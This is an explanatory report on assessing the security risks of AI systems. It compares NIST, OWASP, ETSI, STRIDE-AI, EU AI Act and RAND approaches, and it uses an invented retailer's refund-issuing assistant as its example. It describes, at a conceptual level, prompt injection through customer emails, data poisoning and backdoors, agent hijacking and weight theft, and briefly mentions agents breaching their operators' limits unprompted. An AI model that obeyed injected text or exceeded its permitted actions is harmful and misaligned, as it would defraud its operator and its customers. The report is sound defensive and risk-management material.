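# Assessing the security risks of AI systems: frameworks, stages and limits

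## How a security risk assessment works, and what an AI system adds

A security risk assessment is a procedure for working out how a computer system could be harmed, how likely and how serious each kind of harm would be, and which kinds to address first. Organisations have long assessed ordinary software this way, and current frameworks for AI systems keep most of the procedure and much of its vocabulary.

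Organizations assess risks because protection takes money and attention. The standard American guide is the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), usually called SP 800-30, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Ron Ross, who led the US government task force that wrote it, explained when NIST released it that "we cannot protect everything we own or manage to the highest degree". An assessment gives managers grounds for protecting some things more than others.

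### The vocabulary, on a booking site

A dental practice might let patients book appointments through a website backed by a database of their names, phone numbers and treatment notes. These records are an *asset*, meaning anything whose loss, theft or corruption would do harm.

A *threat* is an actor or event that could harm an asset, and how it would do so. NIST splits the idea into a threat source (a thief who sells medical records) and a threat event (the thief copies the database). The split is useful because several sources can produce the same event. In NIST's example, a server can go offline because an attacker floods it with traffic, an administrator sabotages it or makes a mistake, or the hardware or power fails.

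A *vulnerability* is a weakness that a threat can use. Suppose the site's search box passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the database's command language, instead of a name can then make the database return every patient's record. Security engineers call this SQL injection.

*Likelihood* is the chance that the event happens and does harm within a stated period, such as the next year. *Impact* is the size of that harm, which here consists of the breach of patients' privacy, the fines and the lost business. *Risk* is the combination of the two. A *control* is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact. For example, a developer can reduce the likelihood of this attack almost to zero by rewriting the search box so that the database treats typed text only as text. Moving old treatment notes off the site's database would reduce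 the impact of any theft. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the controls are in place. A thief might still trick a receptionist into giving up a password, for instance, and somebody at the practice has to decide whether to accept that risk.

### The steps and what each passes on

NIST's procedure has four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain. The work of conducting the assessment divides further, and each part feeds the next.

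| Step | Work | Output for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Fix the purpose, scope, assumptions, sources of information and rating method | The boundaries and scales for everything that follows |
| Identify threats | List threat sources, then the events they could cause; drop the irrelevant ones | Relevant threat events, with their possible sources |
| Identify vulnerabilities | Look for weaknesses, and surrounding conditions, that those events could exploit | Weaknesses matched to events, with a severity for each |
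| Judge likelihood | Estimate the chance that each event starts, and the chance that it then does harm | One overall likelihood per event |
| Judge impact | Identify the affected assets and the worst harm to them | One impact level per event |
| Determine risk | Combine likelihood and impact; record the uncertainty | A ranked list of risks |
| Communicate | Report to the people who decide | The basis for choosing controls |
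| Maintain | Watch for changes in threats, weaknesses and controls | An updated assessment, or a fresh start after a large change |

The dental practice might decide to assess the booking site for the coming year and leave out its X-ray machines. It would then list the record thief among its threat sources and find the faulty search box. After judging that an attack is likely to succeed and would be damaging if it did, the practice would rank the theft of records as its top risk.

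Likelihood takes the most judgement. NIST asks the organisation to estimate how likely an attacker is to try and how likely the attempt is to do harm, but lets it choose how to combine the two estimates. It can take the higher, take the lower, use only one of them, or take a weighted average. Suppose the practice has repaired its search box, and rates attempts as highly likely and success as unlikely. The likelihood of the theft of records is then high if the practice takes the higher estimate and low if it takes the lower. As a safeguard, NIST requires the organisation to state its rule and the reasons for its ratings, so that other experts with the same data are more likely to reach the same result. Published scoring systems such as CVSS, which rates the severity of software vulnerabilities, standardise part of this judgement.

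The guide also says that if assessors find no vulnerability or predisposing condition for a threat event, they should give it a very low likelihood of doing harm and consider it no further in that assessment. The final ranking therefore depends on how complete and accurate the list of weaknesses is. NIST reduces this dependence a little by expecting assessors to move back and forth between tasks, since a newly found weakness often suggests a threat that nobody had thought of.

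An organisation chooses its controls after the assessment. In NIST's risk management cycle, it frames its risks, assesses them, responds to them and monitors them, and it decides whether to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept a risk at the response step. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 27005, covers these activities in a single document. ISO (2022) describes its fourth edition as guidance on identifying, assessing and treating information security risks, in support of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for an organisation's whole system of security management. The NIST and ISO approaches are designed to be compatible.

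NIST warns in its guide that risk assessments are often imprecise, because they depend on subjective data and the assessors' skill, and that they are valid only for a limited time. For AI systems, NIST (2026) has also published a mathematical proof in support of continuous monitoring and updating.

### What the order takes for granted

The sequence makes sense only if certain assumptions hold. The four below are inferred from the procedure, and NIST qualifies most of them in its guide.

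*The system can be described.* To prepare, assessors use design documents, data flows and lists of connections, and they match threats to the parts described there. This is realistic for the booking site, because an engineer can read the search box's code and work out what it will do with any text.

*The system's weaknesses can be listed.* NIST acknowledges that the list tends to be long, that an organisation may have to describe its vulnerabilities in general terms, and that new ones emerge as technologies and threats change. But each item is a specific fault in a specific place, such as a missing check or an outdated component.

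*A flaw can be fixed.* NIST traces most vulnerabilities to controls that an organisation has not applied or has applied imperfectly, which implies that someone could apply them properly. Once the developer repairs the search box, it stays repaired until someone changes the code. NIST also recognises that an organisation cannot easily correct some weaknesses, and suggests that redesigning the business process around them may sometimes be better.

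*The attacker is outside.* "Outside" here means outside the software, because NIST's list of threat sources includes employees, trusted administrators and suppliers, as well as accidents, software failures and floods. The booking site can be attacked or break down, but it does not pursue its own course of action.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes security, which protects a system from its environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. Security engineers look for threats, while safety engineers look for *hazards*, conditions that can lead to harm whether or not anyone attacks. Khlaaf concluded that safety engineering methods may suit the harms a machine-learning model causes better than threat modelling, the systematic search for what an attacker could do to a system. That seems right for a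 biased model, where there is no attacker. But many AI systems now handle money and private data, and their assessments have to cover both harm to the system and harm from it.

### A retailer's assistant

This report uses an invented example from here on. A retailer runs a support assistant built on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The assistant reads 10,000 customer emails a month, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to 200 euros without approval. Because it takes actions through tools as well as producing text, it is an *agent*.

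Much of this system is ordinary software, including a mail server, an order database and a connection to a payment service. Any of these may have the same kinds of flaw as the dentist's search box. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI*, NIST takes the view that agents in general have the vulnerabilities of traditional software and some new ones. The new ones come from the model.

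First, the model's behaviour is learned. No programmer wrote down how the assistant should react to every possible complaint; its reactions come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, and from some written instructions from the retailer. Engineers cannot read the weights like code, so nobody can work out in advance how the assistant will respond to every possible text, and a list of its weaknesses includes only those that somebody has found. Repair is also different, because when the assistant grants a refund that it should have refused, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct. The retailer can reword its instructions or filter the emails, and the model's developer can train it further, but these measures shift the model's general tendencies, sometimes changing behaviour that nobody was checking.

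Khlaaf argued that general-purpose models were hard to describe because they had no defined range of operating conditions, and that the number of possible applications made their risks intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf's proposed remedy came from automated driving, where engineers write down an "operational design domain", the specific conditions in which a vehicle should behave properly. The retailer is better placed to define these conditions than the model's developer, because it knows that its assistant only has to deal with orders and refunds. It can restrict what the assistant is for, but it cannot control what customers write in their emails.

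This matters because of the second addition, which is that a language model receives instructions and data in one input. Fixing the dentist's search box worked because a database can receive the command and the visitor's text separately, and never treats the text as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's email and the order record as one sequence of text. If an email says that the refund policy has changed and the sender is owed 200 euros, the model may act on it. This is *prompt injection*, which is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction against its operator's wishes.

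Developers have countermeasures. A request for information that NIST published in the Federal Register (2026) mentions established practices such as least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires, and newer ones such as an instruction hierarchy, in which the model learns to rank its operator's instructions above text from elsewhere. Least privilege limits what an assistant can do once it has been deceived, while an instruction hierarchy makes deception rarer. However, the model's adherence to this ranking is learned and therefore fallible, so the hierarchy offers a far weaker guarantee than the repaired search box did.

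Finally, a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same email can be refused once and get a refund the next time. Suppose a malicious email works in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of missing the problem. An attacker who sends it 100 times has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one refund. Khlaaf warns against borrowing methods that assume components break down at random, so this rate should not be treated like the failure rate of a machine part. The warning matters especially in security, where an attacker can look for the wording that works most often and send only that.

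Even the assumption about outside attackers is less safe with an agent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes a definition for incidents in which an agent breaches its operator's limits through significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that US federal agencies now use in official documents where they earlier wrote "artificial intelligence".)

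### The main classes of attack

NIST also maintains a taxonomy of deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, a field known as adversarial machine learning. The newest version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It builds on an edition of the same name (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The draft classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks for them (NIST, 2026).

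- **Poisoning** corrupts the data from which a model learns. If the assistant's developer trains it on past correspondence, an attacker could plant examples in which a certain odd phrase always leads to a refund. The trained model might then behave normally until the phrase turns up, a result known as a backdoor.
- **Evasion** leaves the model as it is and alters what goes into it. A fraudster might reword a false claim, again and again, until a model that screens emails for fraud lets it through.
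- **Privacy attacks** extract information that should stay confidential, such as another customer's address or passages from the training data.
- **Misuse**, for which the draft's own keyword is "abuse", turns a system's abilities to a purpose that its operator forbids. A customer might get the assistant to compose scam messages at the retailer's expense.
- **Attacks on agents** exploit the power to act. In *agent hijacking*, the attacker plants instructions in something that the agent will read, and the agent carries them out with its own permissions. The fraudster need not break into the payment service, because the assistant already has access to it.

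These classes overlap. Prompt injection through a hidden instruction in an email could extract a stranger's address or trigger a refund, depending on what the attacker wanted. Assessors therefore do better to record the technique and the goal separately, much as NIST separates the threat source from the threat event.

The classes are also not a complete list of weaknesses. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes that NIST explicitly says the terms and definitions in its taxonomy are not meant to be exhaustive. An incomplete list is a bigger problem for an AI model than for ordinary software, because nobody can identify the model's weaknesses from its design. When the procedure drops every threat for which assessors have found no weakness, some real risks will get a very low rating simply because no one has found the attack yet.

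## Choosing a method: the published frameworks and their stages

An organisation that wants to assess an AI system can usually adapt a published method, but documents with similar titles serve different purposes, and most cover only part of what an assessment needs.

A *management framework* describes what an organisation should have in place to deal with risk, such as policies, responsible managers and regular reviews. An *attack catalogue* names and classifies ways of attacking AI systems. Two examples are MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attack techniques and matching mitigations maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, and NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. NIST intends the taxonomy to inform future practice guides by giving the field a common language, so it is not itself a guide to assessment. A *control list* sets out protective measures or requirements. An *assessment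 procedure* gives assessors a series of steps and states what each should produce, as SP 800-30 does.

An organisation usually needs more than one of these. If the retailer used only a management framework, it might have a sound policy and a responsible executive, but nobody would have tested the assistant by sending it a malicious email. Its staff would learn from an attack catalogue that such emails exist, but not whether they matter more than a theft of the order database. If they used only a control list, they could spend weeks on measures suited to a company that trains its own models. A procedure would give them a ranking, but only of the threats they had thought to list, and somebody would still need the authority to act on it.

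### NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

The best-known management framework for AI is NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework published in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Govern covers the whole organisation, while NIST expects users to apply the other three to particular systems and at particular stages of their life.

*Govern* covers policies, responsibilities, training and how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Under this function the retailer would add the assistant to an inventory of its AI systems, make senior managers responsible for decisions about the assistant's risks, and plan for a failure at the model's supplier.

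*Map* establishes the context. The retailer would record what the assistant is for, who uses it, which questions it cannot answer reliably, which components come from suppliers and what harm its mistakes could cause. It would also estimate the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad. NIST expects this work to support an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The retailer might decide, for example, to adopt an assistant that drafts replies but not one that issues refunds.

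*Measure* covers testing before deployment and regularly during operation. NIST wants results reported with measures of uncertainty, and recommends independent review to reduce bias and conflicts of interest. In *Manage*, the organisation ranks its risks, decides how to respond to each, records the risks that remain and prepares for incidents.

NIST does not present these four functions as a fixed sequence. The framework's actions are not a checklist, nor are they necessarily ordered steps. Once governance is in place, an organisation may perform the functions in any order, though NIST expects most users to start with map. This freedom makes the framework usable by a hospital, a bank or a two-person company. It also means that two organisations can both follow it and carry out very different assessments, one with thousands of test attacks and the other with none.

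The AI RMF covers fairness, privacy, safety and transparency as well as security, and only one of the 22 entries under its measure function is specifically about evaluating security and resilience. The *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes the AI RMF as addressing the responsible use of AI broadly and pointing to other NIST frameworks for managing cybersecurity risk. An organisation that adopts the AI RMF therefore still has to find a security method.

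On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. It will replace version 1.0 but keeps the names of the four functions. The change from "AI" to "SI" comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Until NIST finishes version 2.0, version 1.0 is the safer basis for assessments that must stay comparable from year to year.

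### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is filling part of the security gap with IR 8596, by Megas and colleagues. The document is a "profile" of the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), NIST's general guidance for managing cyber-security risk. A profile ranks the CSF's outcomes by importance for a particular setting, in this case organisations that use AI or face attackers who do.

The CSF's six functions are govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Megas and colleagues set out considerations for each function under three headings. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "defend" covers using AI in an organisation's own cyber-defence, and "thwart" covers resilience against attackers who use AI. The retailer's assistant comes mainly under "secure", but "thwart" also applies because a fraudster may use another language model to write hundreds of plausible complaints.

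The six functions cover a security programme from policy to recovery after an incident, and most of the risk assessment described in SP 800-30 fits inside the identify function. The profile therefore covers more than an assessment procedure does, but it covers the assessment itself in less detail. The retailer can use it as a reminder to consider who could alter the assistant's instructions, but still has to choose a way of finding out. Megas and colleagues state that the profile is not meant to replace existing frameworks. NIST is developing a separate series of control overlays, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems.

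The profile is unfinished. NIST published the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. At a January workshop, according to NIST's summary, participants raised the profile's stability over time, the need for consistent AI terminology and the usefulness of worked use cases. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May, the last of them on usability. In November 2026, NIST's project page for the *Cyber SI Profile*, as it is now called, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". An organisation can use the draft as a source of questions, but writing its numbering into a contract or an audit plan would be unwise.

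### Procedures and control lists from other bodies

OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, runs the AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security. The guide's risk analysis starts with questions that determine which threats apply, such as whether the organisation trains the model itself and whether untrusted text can reach the model. The organisation then estimates likelihood and impact, decides how to treat each risk and settles who is responsible. After that, it checks what its suppliers have done, selects controls, and accepts or rejects the remaining risk.

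The questions about responsibility are useful because most organisations buy their models. The retailer did not train the model behind its assistant and cannot inspect the training data. Poisoned data could still harm its customers, so the threat stays on the list, but instead of cleaning the data, the retailer asks how the supplier cleaned it. A procedure written for organisations that build all their own software could easily miss this step.

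Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in 2024. Under their four steps, an organisation assesses the security risks to its system, prioritises the areas to address, identifies and carries out the relevant measures, and evaluates the residual risk to decide whether to accept it or reduce it further. The agency also groups its recommended measures by stage of the system's life, from planning and design to disposal. All of SP 800-30's analysis fits within the first of the four steps, so a company that already has a risk method can keep it and add AI threats, while one without a method would need more detailed instructions.

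MITRE's SAFE-AI mainly serves organisations that already use the US government's Risk Management Framework, which is older than the AI RMF and separate from it. Many agencies have to follow this framework. An agency prepares, categorises a system by the harm its failure could do, selects controls, implements them, assesses them, authorises the system and monitors it. SAFE-AI divides an AI-enabled system into its environment, AI platform, model and data. For each part, it matches threats from a catalogue of attacks with controls from NIST's general catalogue. The retailer has no such risk management process, so starting with SAFE-AI would take a lot of work.

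ETSI, a European standards body, has published EN 304 223, a set of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles are spread over secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. One requires organisations to evaluate threats and manage the resulting risks, and others cover tracking assets, testing and monitoring. The stages follow the system's life, so an assessor who starts with an assistant already in service has missed the design stage and cannot simply work through them in order. The standard is more useful for checking whether the organisation has forgotten something, or for telling a supplier what to provide.

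### A locked sequence

The strictest ordering comes from Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026), in *STRIDE-AI*. STRIDE is an established checklist of six threat types for ordinary software, and they adapt it to AI and build an assessment around it with six phases:

1. Scope definition, which fixes the system to be assessed.
2. Asset discovery, which lists what needs protection.
3. Threat modelling, with the adapted checklist.
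4. Vulnerability assessment, a search for weaknesses that the threats could use.
5. Penetration testing, in which testers attack the system with permission.
6. Reporting, with remedies in order of priority.

A web tool guides the assessor through these phases and locks each later one until the assessor has met its prerequisites. The tool records details of the system, matches its model type to entries in MITRE ATLAS and in OWASP's list of ten leading risks for language-model applications, calculates risk scores and produces a report. Because the tool combines a procedure with two attack catalogues, a small organisation has less work to do in fitting them together.

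Having to list the assets before testing stops a hurried assessor from presenting the output of an automated scan as a risk assessment. Automated tools can send a chatbot hundreds of known attack prompts within an hour or so, but such a scan might show that the retailer's assistant will write a rude poem and miss that it can pay out money. An assessor who has already listed the assets is more likely to test refunds.

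But software can check that an assessor has filled in a step far more easily than it can check that the answers are right, so an incomplete list of assets could still open the next phase. Testing also often reveals things that belong in earlier phases. Suppose a tester finds that the assistant reads the text inside attached images, which nobody had mentioned. Attackers would have a new route, and the retailer would need to return to its threat model. SP 800-30 provides for this kind of movement between tasks. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz describe how their tool controls progress, but set no rule for when a later finding should send the assessor back to an earlier phase.

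Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz followed a different sequence in their own case study, which assessed a chatbot in a test environment. They reported five phases: mapping the attack surface, applying the threat checklist, testing, mitigation and re-assessment. The study's best-known result, a fall in the share of successful attacks from 80% to 15%, depends on mitigation and re-assessment. The six-phase lifecycle ends with a report and includes neither. An organisation that adopts it should add both, or it will have a list of recommended repairs but no evidence that they worked.

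### The stages side by side

The table below matches these methods to the steps of SP 800-30, combining some steps for readability. The last column lists the main things a user would have to get from elsewhere.

| Method | Prepare | Identify threats and vulnerabilities | Judge likelihood and impact, determine risk | Communicate and maintain | What the method leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
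| AI RMF 1.0 | Govern, map | Map, measure | Map for estimates, manage for ranking | All four functions, repeated | A list of attacks, a test procedure, a scoring rule |
| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Govern, identify | Identify | Identify | Govern, detect, respond, recover | Step-by-step instructions, a scoring rule |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Questions about the system | Identify risks | Evaluate risks | Communicate, monitor, reassess | A fixed scoring rule |
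| Singapore's guidelines | Part of the risk assessment | Risk assessment | Risk assessment, prioritisation | Review of residual risk | Detailed instructions for the risk assessment |
| SAFE-AI | Prepare, categorise | Threats to each part of the system | Categorise, for impact | Authorise, monitor | Ready-made likelihood ratings |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Design requirements, asset tracking | Threat evaluation, testing | Required, without a set scale | Updates, monitoring, disposal | A scoring and ranking procedure |
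| STRIDE-AI | Scope definition, asset discovery | Threat modelling, vulnerability assessment, penetration testing | Calculator in the tool, no separate phase | Reporting | Re-testing, acceptance of residual risk, monitoring |

All seven frameworks cover finding threats in some form. They differ most in their guidance on judging likelihood and impact. STRIDE-AI supplies a numerical scale, while most of the others leave the choice to the organisation. NIST wrote SP 800-30 in 2012 for information systems in general, so its lists of example threats contain nothing like prompt injection, and an assessor has to add the AI attacks from a newer catalogue.

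SP 800-30 and the AI RMF also order the work differently. In SP 800-30, assessors identify vulnerabilities before they judge likelihood. In the AI RMF, they estimate likelihood and magnitude in the map function but do most testing in the measure function, which usually comes later. NIST suggests basing the early estimates on expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders.

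For an AI system, the estimate is worth making twice, once before testing and once after. The retailer needs the early estimate to decide what to test. It can learn from other companies' incidents that malicious emails are a plausible danger, and decide to spend most of its testing budget on them. But those incidents are weak evidence about its own assistant, whose model, instructions and tools differ from everyone else's. After testing, the retailer can replace part of the early estimate with its own results, so that its ranking doesn't rest only on other companies' systems.

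### How much the frameworks cover

Comparing the activities each method includes, as above, does not measure how many real weaknesses a team would find by following it. To measure that, researchers would have to give several teams the same AI system, assign them different methods, and compare each team's findings with a list of weaknesses that were planted or independently established. They would need several teams for each method, since one skilled tester could make a poor procedure look good.

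The evidence published with the frameworks falls well short of this. When NIST released the AI RMF, it said it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness later, and encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved how they manage risk. It listed expected benefits, including clearer decisions on whether to deploy a system and better information sharing. These expectations are reasonable, but an organisation could achieve all of them and still overlook a serious weakness.

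Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz compare eight frameworks, including their own, in a table. They give a key limitation for each of the other seven, but only a dash for their own. For example, they describe the AI RMF as "non-prescriptive" and say that MITRE ATLAS has no assessment steps, Microsoft's guidance on testing by attack needs many resources, and Google's security framework is tied to one vendor.

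The rest of Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's paper contradicts the dash. They criticise OWASP's list for covering only large language models, but acknowledge in their limitations section that STRIDE-AI is itself optimised for such models and does not yet cover reinforcement learning or attacks that combine text with images or sound. They also acknowledge that their scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement and that they have validated the framework on only one chatbot, in a test environment. Their descriptions of the other frameworks are mostly fair, but their comparison contains no measurements, and they had an obvious interest in the result.

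Their case study is also weak evidence for the six-phase sequence itself. They conclude that their threat model correctly predicted indirect prompt injection, in which the malicious instruction reaches the model through a document or email rather than the user's own message. But the chatbot took customer emails as input, and researchers had described this attack in 2023, so a competent assessor with a short list of known attacks would probably have predicted it too. The fall in successful attacks shows that the repairs helped in that test environment. It cannot show that the six phases led to repairs that a less formal assessment would have missed, because no second team used another method for comparison. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz plan a study with several assessors, which could at least show whether different people reach similar scores with their method.

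Until somebody runs such comparisons, it is hard to justify choosing a framework because it is supposedly more complete than its rivals. Better grounds are whether it suits the organisation's role as a builder or buyer of models, whether staff can carry it out, and whether its output supports the decision managers have to make. Even a modest procedure may be an improvement for many organisations. HiddenLayer reported in 2025 that 61% of organisations deploying AI had no dedicated security strategy for it (cited in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz). HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so the figure deserves some caution.

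### What the law requires

Most of these documents are voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some form of risk assessment for certain AI systems. It places the heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who receives public benefits.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, taking account of data collected after the product goes on the market. They must also adopt measures that bring the remaining risk to a level they judge acceptable, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

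This sequence resembles the one in SP 800-30, but it covers different harms. A company using SP 800-30 may rank risks by the harm to its own operations. Article 9 requires the provider to consider harm to the people the system affects, even if the provider would lose nothing. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz cite the Act as one reason organisations need structured audits. Their six phases could supply security evidence for such an audit, but a security assessment alone would not satisfy Article 9, because a hiring system can discriminate without anyone attacking it.

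Article 15 deals with security more directly, requiring high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. It lists several attacks that providers must address where appropriate, including poisoning of data or models, inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality, but it does not prescribe a procedure for finding them.

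As adopted, the EU AI Act required most high-risk systems to comply from 2 August 2026, and AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws to comply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. For a provider checking its deadline, the current consolidated text of the Act is more reliable than guides, many of which still give the original dates.

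Article 55 applies instead to developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could harm society on a large scale. These developers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

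Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. The code commits its signatories to model systemic risks with methods that are at least "state of the art", but does not specify which methods qualify. This wording is defensible because a method named in 2025 could soon be obsolete. But there is so little evidence about which methods find the most risks that a regulator would struggle to show that a developer had chosen one below the state of the art. Two developers could use quite different methods and both argue that they had kept their commitment.

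Most of this does not apply to the retailer's assistant. Answering complaints and issuing small refunds are not among the Act's high-risk uses, and the retailer did not develop the underlying model. The Act does require that customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation imposes a more important duty, because the assistant handles customers' personal data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk and, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing the security measures. The retailer cannot judge what is appropriate without assessing the risk, but the law lets it choose the method.

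### The retailer's choice

The retailer could sensibly base its assessment on SP 800-30, because it ends in a ranked list of risks and allows movement between steps. It can add the govern function from the AI RMF, so that somebody has the authority to restrict the assistant if the results are bad. OWASP's questions can help it separate its own responsibilities from those of the model's supplier, and MITRE ATLAS can supply attacks that were unknown in 2012. It can also follow STRIDE-AI's rule of listing assets before testing, and test again after repairs, as in the STRIDE-AI case study.

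Combining these documents is harder because they define their terms differently. In NIST's AI RMF, "impacts" include benefits, while in SP 800-30 "impact" means harm. The retailer should choose one set of definitions and translate the rest into it before scoring begins. It should also record the edition of every document it uses, so that next year's assessors can tell whether a change in the results came from the assistant or from the method. NIST's attack taxonomy, its Cyber AI Profile and version 2.0 of its risk management framework are all drafts and may change.

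## Setting the scope: what is protected, and who answers for it

Setting the scope means drawing a boundary around the system, listing the assets inside it and naming someone to answer for each. If the retailer leaves the payment service out of its assessment, nobody will look for ways to misuse that service, however well the testers examine everything else.

### Drawing the boundary

For ordinary software, assessors can often draw the boundary around the machines and programs the organisation runs. This works poorly for the support assistant, because the retailer does not run the model. The retailer sends each email over the internet to the model developer's servers and receives text back.

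A better method is to start from the model and draw the boundary around everything that can put text into its input and everything that its output can change. For the assistant, the inputs include customers' emails, the refund policy and the order records. If warehouse staff can type notes into an order record, the notes field is also part of the system, even though few people would think of it as AI. The effects of its output include replies to customers and payments.

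Assessors can check the boundary against the four elements in *SAFE-AI*, by Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025): environment, AI platform (the application software and operating system), model and data. Somebody has to address each risk in at least one of these elements. The data element covers only training and tuning data, so assessors have to add the text that the model reads in daily use.

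### What goes on the asset list

Poisoning attacks target the *training data* and the *fine-tuning data*, the smaller set that adapts a trained model to a task. The *weights* are the numbers that training produces. The *system prompt* contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model receives with every request. An attacker who edited it could change the refund policy for every customer at once. *Retrieved documents* are texts the application looks up and adds to the model's input, and *credentials* are the passwords and keys that let the assistant use other services.

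*Tools* are the functions that an agent can call, such as "issue refund". The agent's *powers* are what those tools can do with its credentials, and they are easy to overlook because there is no file or machine to list. If the assistant paid the maximum refund of 200 euros on each of its 10,000 emails a month, it would pay out 2 million euros a month, so the list should record the total it can pay out as well as the limit on one refund.

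An ordinary IT inventory covers part of this by listing hardware, software and services, usually with an owner for each. It might include the system prompt as just another configuration file, without noting that changing a sentence in it could cost money. A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions, so when researchers report a flaw in a component, an organisation can look up which of its products use that component. The list can also include a model's name and version, but these reveal much less. They do not show what data the model was trained on, and the same version can behave differently under another system prompt.

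In their draft, Megas and colleagues see no need to change ordinary hardware practice when securing AI systems. For software, the difficulty is noticing AI features in products an organisation has bought. They give data inventories top priority and want them to cover where data came from, what agreements and consent apply to it, and how it changes during training, since an unexplained change could be a sign of poisoning. For AI tools used in cyber-defence, they suggest listing models, keys, agents and data, together with their connections and permissions. The retailer would benefit from using the same list for its assistant.

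Assets can also change category. Kressel and colleagues warn that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, the organisation must treat the model as sensitive too, because someone may be able to extract the information by querying it. If the retailer fine-tunes a model on customers' emails, the new weights will need the same protection as the emails.

### Model weights and RAND's five levels

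The weights are often the most valuable asset a model's developer has to protect. The American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why in a study of how to protect them from theft. Weights are the product of all the money spent on training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture and some computing power to run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

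RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or routes to the weights, from published sources and interviews with about 30 experts, and grouped them into nine categories. The vectors ranged from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and attackers had already used the vast majority of them. Strong protection in one category did not make up for weakness in another. For instance, an attacker could steal a forgotten second copy of the weights however well the first was protected. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), each by the attackers it should stop.

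| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Storage on servers only, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that hinder copying, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four layers |
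| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought that the measures for SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore based on expert judgement about which measures should work, not on measurements of their effectiveness.

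The study also covered only theft. RAND left out poisoned training data, most prompt injection and models whose weights are openly available, so a developer could reach SL4 and still release a model with a backdoor. RAND's separate *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) covers AI security in general.

Two leading developers have since used the levels to describe security, with reservations. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of measures. It recommends "level 2+", meaning SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that could add severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyber-attacks or manipulation. It recommends level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI development and level 4 for models that could do all the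 work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. Google DeepMind may accept a lower level if, for example, its security is at least as strong as what others apply to similar models.

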